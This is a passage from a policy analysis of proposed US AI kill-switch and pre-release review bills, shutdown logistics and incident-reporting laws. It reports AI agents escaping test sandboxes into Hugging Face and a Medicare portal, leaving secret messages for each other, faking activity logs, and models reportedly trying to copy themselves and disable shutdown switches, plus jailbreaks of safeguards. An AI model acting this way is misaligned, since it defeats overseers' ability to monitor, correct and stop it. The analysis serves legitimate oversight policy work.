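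### State laws and the prospects for a vote

In July, FRONTIER's supporters presented uniform rules as one of the bill's main benefits. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of its sponsors, welcomed common standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Uniformity matters more for release decisions than for most regulation. Developers usually launch a model nationwide at once, so if two states required approval, the slower one would determine the national release date.

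The November revision removed that uniformity, and MONITOR and SAFE never included it. Hashim and colleagues call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The change protects existing state laws and allows stronger ones, including proposals that California officials published in November. But a limit on state laws was what many Republicans most wanted from a federal bill. LawAI describes Obernolte as a longtime advocate of preemption who accepted real federal oversight in return. Without preemption, the bill's sponsors may have trouble keeping Republican votes.

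The bills have little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Schiff introduced MONITOR a month before that date. FRONTIER was still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. SAFE's sponsors, who included one Republican, were asking for comments in November. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been pending since September 2025, and the AI Safety Board bill has not passed. The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft, and its drafters have moved on to FRONTIER. Anthropic's text is a company's proposal and is under revision.

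Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill, Kennedy's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. But in October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the November election to pass a bill of their own choosing, such as the one from Thune and Klobuchar. Sponsors can reintroduce any of these bills in January, but the bills will need new numbers and committee referrals.

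## Ordering the shutdown of a model already in use

The shutdown order against Fable 5 was improvised. Two bills and one discussion draft in Congress deal directly with emergency shutdowns, but none is law.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut a model down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, followed in September with the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism. The draft SAFE AI Act also includes a power to halt a model in an emergency.

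| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has happened | The company's own judgement | "A serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA | The company | Presumably the new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| How long it lasts | No limit | As long as the company chooses | Left open |
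| Review | DHS reconsiders within about a week; a federal appeals court can hear a challenge | No government order to review | "Due process", details left open |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day for having no switch, $20 million a day for defying an order | None reported | Civil penalties, amount left open |

The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before signing an order. The House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million, and CISA would update these definitions every year. The bill sets no separate start date for the power to issue orders, so DHS could presumably use it as soon as the bill became law. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months later.

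Kennedy tried to pass his bill through the Senate's fast-track procedure on 16 September. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay. He told Fox News he saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

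When the company controls the switch, its engineers can act without waiting for three government departments to confer. But this does not help when the company and officials disagree about the danger. Anthropic could already have switched Fable 5 off on 12 June, but chose not to until the letter arrived. Kennedy's bill would matter more for a company that had no working switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the House bill, told Roll Call in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

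### What counts as an emergency

Under the House bill, DHS can issue an order only after it determines that one of these has happened outside structured testing:

- a model has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model has done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model has concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
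- there has been a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of the four triggers requires harm, so it is the only one that fits The Next Web's description of the bar as high, "at least on paper". A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The restraint on officials in such a case is the rule that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

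The exemption for testing might have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident that prompted the bill. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. DHS could argue that the testing was no longer controlled once the models had left their enclosure, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could rely on that phrase. Limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would solve this problem.

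The bill also deals mainly with models that misbehave, and much less with people who misuse them. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, the model did what they asked. That fits none of the four triggers until someone uses such a technique to cause deaths or damage on the required scale. Under SAFE's trigger, as the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it, officials could act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to show that the danger was both serious and immediate.

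### The first week of an order

If DHS orders a shutdown under the House bill, the company must, as soon as practicable, carry out the order, warn users as far as it can, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The company must also preserve the model's weights and its activity records, because investigators need both to find the cause of the problem, and must keep guarding the weights against theft.

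The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to answer. If DHS has not answered by Monday 8 March, its silence counts as a refusal. The model stays off throughout. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April.

Because the order has no end date, DHS can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. It would be better if the order expired after seven days unless the secretary renewed it in writing. The bill already allows seven days for reconsideration. With an expiry date, the model would return if officials lost interest in the case or could not support it.

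A $20 million fine is large even for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. Such a developer takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine is more than a third of its daily revenue, and a single model may earn less than $20 million a day. DHS can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but it can meanwhile ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

A clause meant to forgive small mistakes could weaken these provisions. It excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would give a company a month to fix, without penalty, a software bug that made its kill switch fail during an emergency. Congress should exclude failures during an emergency order from the clause.

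### Who can reach the off switch

Shutdown time is the total time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut off the model. How long the last step takes depends most on where the model runs. The times below are rough estimates for a prepared company.

| Where the model runs | Who has to act | Time to stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Seconds to hours | Programs the model has already started elsewhere |
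| Several cloud companies | The developer and every host | Hours | Copies at the slowest host |
| A customer's own systems | Usually the customer | Hours to days | Copies on disconnected machines |
| Open weights | Everyone who has a copy | No reliable limit | Any copy whose owner ignores the order |

A developer can shut down its own service by refusing new requests, ending the sessions in progress and shutting down the servers. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI said a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure covers the mechanical step on computers that OpenAI controls. It does not include the time officials need to reach a decision, or show how quickly the company could disconnect every customer. Anthropic took about four and a half hours to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it received the letter.

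Even in 35 seconds, a model generating 100 tokens a second produces 3,500 tokens, enough for dozens of short commands. A thousand copies would produce 3.5 million. Stopping the model also does not undo its work. If an agent has scheduled a program to run every night on a customer's server, that program will still run after the model is stopped. An order therefore has to cover the credentials and programs the agent left behind as well as the model.

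Large developers often sell their models through cloud providers, which may run copies in their own data centres. Each host has to block new requests, end running sessions and turn off any capacity reserved for particular customers. If three hosts take one, three and nine hours, the full shutdown takes nine hours, and an attacker can still use the model through the slowest host for the last six. The developer can shorten this by agreeing on a shutdown procedure with them in advance and keeping an up-to-date list of every host and version.

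The House bill is somewhat unclear about who would receive the order. A cloud company that earns $500 million a year from such models could be covered, but a smaller host would not be, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with that host to shut the model down. DHS should be able to send one order to the developer and all its hosts at once. Otherwise, a host might hear about the emergency from another host before it hears from DHS.

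A bank or a defence agency may run a licensed model on its own machines so that its data never leaves them, and the developer may have no connection to those machines. Under the House bill, a shutdown order could apply to a developer that cannot turn the model off, but the bill does not cover the customer, who can.

One option is a licence that expires. If the software needs a new digital key every 24 hours, the developer can stop the model within a day by withholding the key. But a fault in the key system could also stop the model on the same day in every bank and agency that uses it, and an isolated network cannot fetch a key automatically. For such customers, a named person with a duty to act and a phone line staffed at night may work better than software.

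An order to shut down an open-weight model can end the developer's hosted version and official downloads, but it cannot retrieve existing copies, and the people officials worry about most are the least likely to delete theirs. The House bill covers companies that offer a model through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which may not include a plain download. DHS would have to consider how developers distribute weights when it updated the definitions. An order can reach closed-weight models, and Lieu based his argument for urgency on those. His office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

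A model may also resist being shut down. Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. If a copy escapes, officials face much the same problem as with open weights, except that they may not know the copy exists. The switch should therefore cut power, network access or credentials from outside the model's reach, rather than depend on the model obeying an instruction. At companies where AI writes most of the code, it also matters who wrote and tested the shutdown software. Engineers should test that software regularly, without relying on the model, so that they can find faults before a real shutdown is needed.

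### What dependent users lose

When a developer withdraws a model without warning, everything built on it stops working too. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for businesses. Paul raised it for medicine, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. They probably would not, since the duty would fall on the developer. The more serious problem is that the doctors' software would stop working when the developer used the switch.

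Suppose hospitals use a model to check 200,000 prescriptions a day, and for every 10,000 it catches one serious error that staff would have missed, or 20 a day. If the model is unavailable for 18 days, as Fable 5 was, and nothing replaces it, hospitals miss 360 serious errors. If they can switch immediately to an older model that catches 90% as many, they miss 36.

The true numbers would vary widely between hospitals, and one where pharmacists still check every prescription would lose little. The danger is greatest where staff have stopped doing the work themselves. Software companies face a milder form of the problem. Their programmers can wait a few days, but automated systems that answer customers or patch security flaws have to keep running. The companies would all look for a replacement at the same time, and other developers might not have the computing capacity to serve them.

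Before signing a shutdown order, an official should ask what users will fall back on. The order against Fable 5 left Anthropic's older models available. Older models cannot serve as a fallback if they share the fault, which is plausible when a developer has trained them in similar ways. A hospital is safer with a second supplier or a manual procedure, but its staff have to practise using it.

The House bill only partly addresses this. When DHS writes the rules on shutdown capability, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. A shutdown could satisfy that test and still do more harm to patients than the incident did. The secretary should have to weigh both harms and record the result in the report to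 Congress that the bill already requires after each order.

### Narrower orders

Full shutdown is often unnecessary. The measures DHS must consider in its rules include slowing a model down, limiting who can use it and disabling one of its capabilities. The right choice depends on what is causing the danger.

| Danger | Narrower order | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A few users are planning attacks | Suspend their accounts | They open new ones |
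| A technique gets past the safeguards | Block the technique or the function it exposes | Someone finds a variant |
| Agents take actions nobody requested | Remove their access to the internet and other tools, but keep text answers | The harmful programs are already running |
| Officials do not yet know how far a problem extends | Limit each user's speed or volume of use | One harmful answer may be enough |
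| A model hides its actions from monitors | None is dependable | |

A narrower order is easier to justify in court and less harmful to users, so officials can issue it earlier, on weaker evidence. An order to slow the model is the most useful example. If an agent is probing 1,000 computers an hour and the developer cuts its speed by 90%, investigators have ten hours to do what they would otherwise have had to do in one. The same limit could make a hospital's prescription check too slow to use, so the developer needs to draw up a list of users to exempt before an emergency.

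Exemptions make sense when the danger comes from people misusing the model, because a hospital pharmacist is unlikely to use it for a cyberattack. They make much less sense when the model itself has begun to ignore instructions or deceive its monitors, because a hospital is one of the worst places to leave such a model running. Narrower limits would also be hard to trust in that case, because the developer would be checking them with monitors the model had already evaded. Officials should then order a full shutdown, moving hospitals to their backups first if that delays it by only minutes.

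## What a delay costs and what it buys

Holding a model before launch is less disruptive than switching it off later, because nobody depends on it yet. But during the delay, people who would have used the new model must do their work with an older one, or not do it at all. Nobody records this loss directly, and the best available data come from Europe, where developers have sometimes released models later than in the United States, or not released them.

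### Late and missing releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the US. When a model was late or never released there, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

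| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, web version only | None |

The researchers counted 68 cases. They apparently treated the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. They tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of the cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

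Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more problems than text models. The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and being slow to explain how it applies to language models.

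The 11% counts a model that came a week late the same as one that never came, so it doesn't measure how much use Europeans lost. The 71 days refer to Claude 3 Opus, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index (a ranking of models by overall ability) while people in the EU waited for the web version. European software developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans.

Delays also became rarer. GovAI found no delays in the EU or the UK for models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, though companies offered some models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations. One possible explanation GovAI gives is that regulators had clarified the rules by then. If so, some of the earlier delays came from uncertainty about the law rather than from its requirements.

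The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Developers may behave differently now that they can be fined. The finding is even weaker evidence about mandatory review, since the Act does not make developers wait for approval. Because the study measures delay against the US launch date, it would not detect a delay caused by a US law that held a model back everywhere at once.

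*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, as saying that policymakers should "consider delays to model access as a factor" when they design rules. GovAI adds that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is. The export order against Fable 5, which cut off Europeans along with everyone else, supports this view.

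### Objections to mandatory review

Castro argues against pre-approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written in May 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argues that developers replace their models within months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Nobody has proposed a review that long for AI, but even a 30-day review would take up about half the usual interval between flagship models at Anthropic or OpenAI, and agencies sometimes miss deadlines.

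Castro also rejects the comparison with medicines. He considers models closer to software or publishing, and the United States normally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of approving speech in advance. This argument is weaker for a model that breaks into computers than for one that writes essays. Liability after the event is also weakest for catastrophes, as Khan argued.

His political objection is stronger. He writes that if a release needs permission, technical decisions "inevitably become political ones", and developers will compete on their standing with regulators. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) makes the related argument that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

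Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, agrees with much of this. He doubts that officials would have withdrawn GPT-5.5, which he says has similar abilities to Fable 5, after the same kind of phone call. But he thinks Congress should replace the informal power with a published procedure, since the White House already has what he calls a standing veto. That is a good argument while an administration is willing to use export law and private requests to delay releases. Under a president who was not, a new licensing law would add a power that officials had stopped using.

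Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) says a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrode state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act do not meet that condition, because all three would leave stricter state laws in place.

Large firms bear the cost of compliance more easily, and they also tend to get early access while everyone else waits. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the launch partners for Project Glasswing, its limited preview of Mythos. Sexton wants a system that does not deter competition, but he also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get models first. That would make the large firms' advantage permanent unless officials included small utilities and volunteer software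 projects among them.

Castro's last objection is that American firms would wait while foreign ones carried on, and attackers would download an open-weight model instead. Closed models do have only a short lead over open-weight ones. Barry measured it for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February.

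However, a 30-day review of every model would shorten that lead by 30 days in total, not by another 30 days with each release, provided American developers kept working on the next model during each review. Chinese developers sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The objection is stronger against long holds, and against any hold on a model when people can already download another with the same abilities.

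### The case for waiting

If a government delays a model by mistake, users lose some weeks of use, but a mistaken release may do permanent damage. Sexton warns of catastrophic and possibly irreversible harm, and notes that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. He wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for open weights and for biological weapons. It is weaker for a hosted model with a faulty filter, since the developer can often repair the filter after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

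The other argument for a delay is that defenders need time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. A delay helps defenders only if they get the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, before attackers do. Keeping a model inside the developer for 30 days does not by itself fix any of the flaws in a bank's software.

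### What defenders did with a head start

The largest test of this so far is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. Within weeks, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

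How many flaws got fixed depended mostly on who owned the code:

| Code | Reported or found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, by Mozilla | 271 | 271, in one version of the browser |
| Companies' own code, using Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | More than 2,100 in three weeks |
| Anthropic's own systems | Not stated | More than 18,000 by November |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws only | 530 by 22 May | 75 |
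| Open-source projects, all flaws | 5,087 by 2 November | 629 |

The figure for Anthropic's systems comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) and covers security issues generally. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so the companies in the second row could make their repairs without a preview.

The open-source figures are disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's dashboard. The 217 are the findings marked as fixed on the company's public list, while the 629 include every flaw for which the project has published a patch, whether or not the project answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of safety, but it is still only 12% of the reports. Cornelißen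 also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Most of the reported flaws were still open, so that average presumably covered only the quick repairs. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had still not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it gave the projects another 30 days.

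If all 629 patches came in the 209 days between the preview's launch and 2 November, the rate was roughly three a day, and another 30 days would add about 90. At that rate, the 4,458 remaining reports would take about four years, though many are probably not worth fixing. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as low severity.

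Too few people are available to check and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. A longer delay would not give them more staff, and paying some of them might achieve more than another month of waiting.

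Schneier (2026), a security expert, was suspicious of Project Glasswing. He wrote in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because they would help attackers. But that reason does not apply to the number of flaws each partner has fixed, which would show whether the preview worked.

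The head start lasted about five months. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese model could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Other models are also rediscovering the same flaws, which Anthropic gave as a reason for shortening its disclosure window for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. VulnCheck's count of duplicate findings rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, which is consistent with this rediscovery, although a duplicate can also mean that someone has already fixed the flaw.

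A preview of a few months was probably a big help to organisations that own their code and employ engineers, and much less help to volunteer projects. Restrictions can also hurt defenders who are left out. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. It also says that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models would not help. Officials who restrict a model therefore need a quick way to give access to defenders who were not on the first list.

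### A break-even calculation

Leaving aside any gain to defenders, a review is worth its delay if

p × H > c × T

Here p is the chance that the review finds a serious defect the developer would have missed, H is the harm avoided by fixing it, c is the cost of one day's delay, and T is the number of days the review adds.

The values below are guesses. The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day. If customers value its new model about a fifth more than the old one, a day's delay costs about $10 million. The high figure allows for benefits to users beyond what they pay.

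| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one day's delay (c) | $2 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Chance of finding a serious defect (p) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Harm avoided by fixing it (H) | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |

H is the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that the defect would have led to one, and both numbers are guesses. The low figure assumes a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophe under California and New York law. The middle figure assumes a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each. The high figure assumes a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths.

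With the middle values, a 30-day delay costs $300 million and avoids an expected $50 million of harm, so it is not worth it. If H is low, the review is not worth it under any combination of the other values in the table, since at best it avoids an expected $2 million of harm at a cost of $60 million. If H is high, the review is worth it in every combination except the least favourable one, with a 1% chance of finding a defect and a cost of $50 million a day.

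H therefore determines the result, and it is also the most uncertain input. Guesses for H differ by a factor of 10,000, compared with 25 for c and 20 for p. CAISI could narrow the range for p by publishing how many of its evaluations led a developer to fix something serious. H is harder to narrow down because it depends on attacks that have not happened.

The evidence from 2026 is thin and covers only hacking. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Both findings suggest a lower H than the warnings implied, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

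H also shrinks when attackers have an alternative. Repairing the safeguards on a hosted model prevents much less harm once a comparable open-weight model is available. Until then, a repair can protect people.

Officials have more control over T. With the middle values, the review breaks even if it adds five days, which is feasible when most of the review overlaps with the developer's own testing. Officials also control how many people do the work. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year. Spread over 30 reviews, that is $3.3 million each, or about a third of what one day's delay costs. If understaffing adds even a day to each review, it costs more than it saves in salaries.

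A single review period for all models would ignore these differences. A 30-day delay is hard to justify for a hosted model that is slightly better than its predecessor at writing software. It is much easier to justify for an open-weight model that may help people make biological weapons, because H is larger and the developer cannot repair the safeguards after release.

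## Reporting safety incidents to the government

It is hard to estimate how much harm a review prevents, partly because governments know little about how often and how badly models fail. Developers hold most of that information. California, New York and the EU therefore require developers to send the government incident reports about dangerous events or failures. But the state laws did not clearly cover any of the break-ins by AI agents that became public in 2026.

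### Which events count, and the deadlines

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
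| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

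- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

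*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois use the same definition. Under that definition, a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt. All frontier developers in California have to report, but SB 53's penalty applies only to large ones.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report these "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports and also requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. Signatories have two days to report a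 disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days for a death and 15 for the other harms. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Access to the reports is restricted. Cal OES and California's Attorney General can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain them through a records request. In the EU, the AI Office and national authorities must keep reports confidential, though Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

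### A break-in on a Monday

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on Monday 1 February 2027, when all three sets of rules will be in force. At 9 am the model gets out of its test environment and into an outside company's server, where it copies some files. Nobody is hurt. At noon on Wednesday an engineer reading the logs realises what happened. At noon on Friday the developer's lawyers conclude that it was a critical safety incident.

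| | Is it reportable? | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the agent deceived its developer and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Wednesday, on discovery | Thursday 18 February |
| New York | Same test as California | Friday noon, when the developer determines that an incident occurred | Noon on Monday 8 February |
| EU Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Wednesday, when the developer learns that its model was involved | Monday 8 February |

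If the agent did not try to hide what it was doing, neither state requires a report. If it deleted log entries to keep its developer from noticing, the incident probably meets the deception part of the definition. The exclusion for tests would not apply, because the developer was testing hacking, not deception. The lawyers would still have to decide whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

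The New York deadline depends on when the 72 hours begin. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the March 2026 amendment, counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* counts from the incident itself, which would make the report due at 9 am on Thursday, 21 hours after the engineer found out. The first reading is more workable, but it lets a company postpone the deadline by having its lawyers deliberate. California's wording, "discovering the critical safety incident", leaves room for a similar argument about when the reporting period begins.

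The EU answer is only "probably" because the model is unreleased and the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. However, one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model.

Even a more dangerous case may not trigger California's 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose the server belongs to a hospital and the agent has switched off patient alarms. If no patient has been hurt yet and the agent has hidden nothing, the event fits none of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, so the rule does not apply.

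### Incidents that the state laws missed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was much like this example. Arnold and Llerena compared it with the state definition and quickly ruled out the three categories that require harm. For the fourth, they thought one could argue that there was deception, since the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide, but they doubted that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

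KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason, that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI's test was one.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

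The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than Arnold and Llerena had in July. An official who knew about them could reasonably have concluded that the incident was reportable, although the question of catastrophic risk would remain open. Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for making a report depend on facts that officials can learn only from the report.

Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. In the summer it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and its own assessment in September found no attempt at concealment. If an agent breaks into another company's systems without hiding it from its developer, the state laws require a report only if the break-in causes enough harm.

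Another case shows how hard the exclusion for tests would be to apply. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. According to KQED, the model did so and then built its own route to the wider internet. The researcher had not asked it to build that route, and it is unclear how much of such an episode counts as behaviour the test was "designed to elicit".

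Cal OES told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. A law that covered every failed command and harmless test result would overwhelm the office with reports, but reports of agents entering outsiders' systems would be manageable. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, and an office with a handful of staff could read that many.

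### The Medicare breach

On 19 June an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

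| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
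| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A legal deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the 29 days after OpenAI documented the breach, not the longer period of up to 54 days before that. If the Code's five-day rule had applied from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 17 August, more than three weeks before it sent the email.

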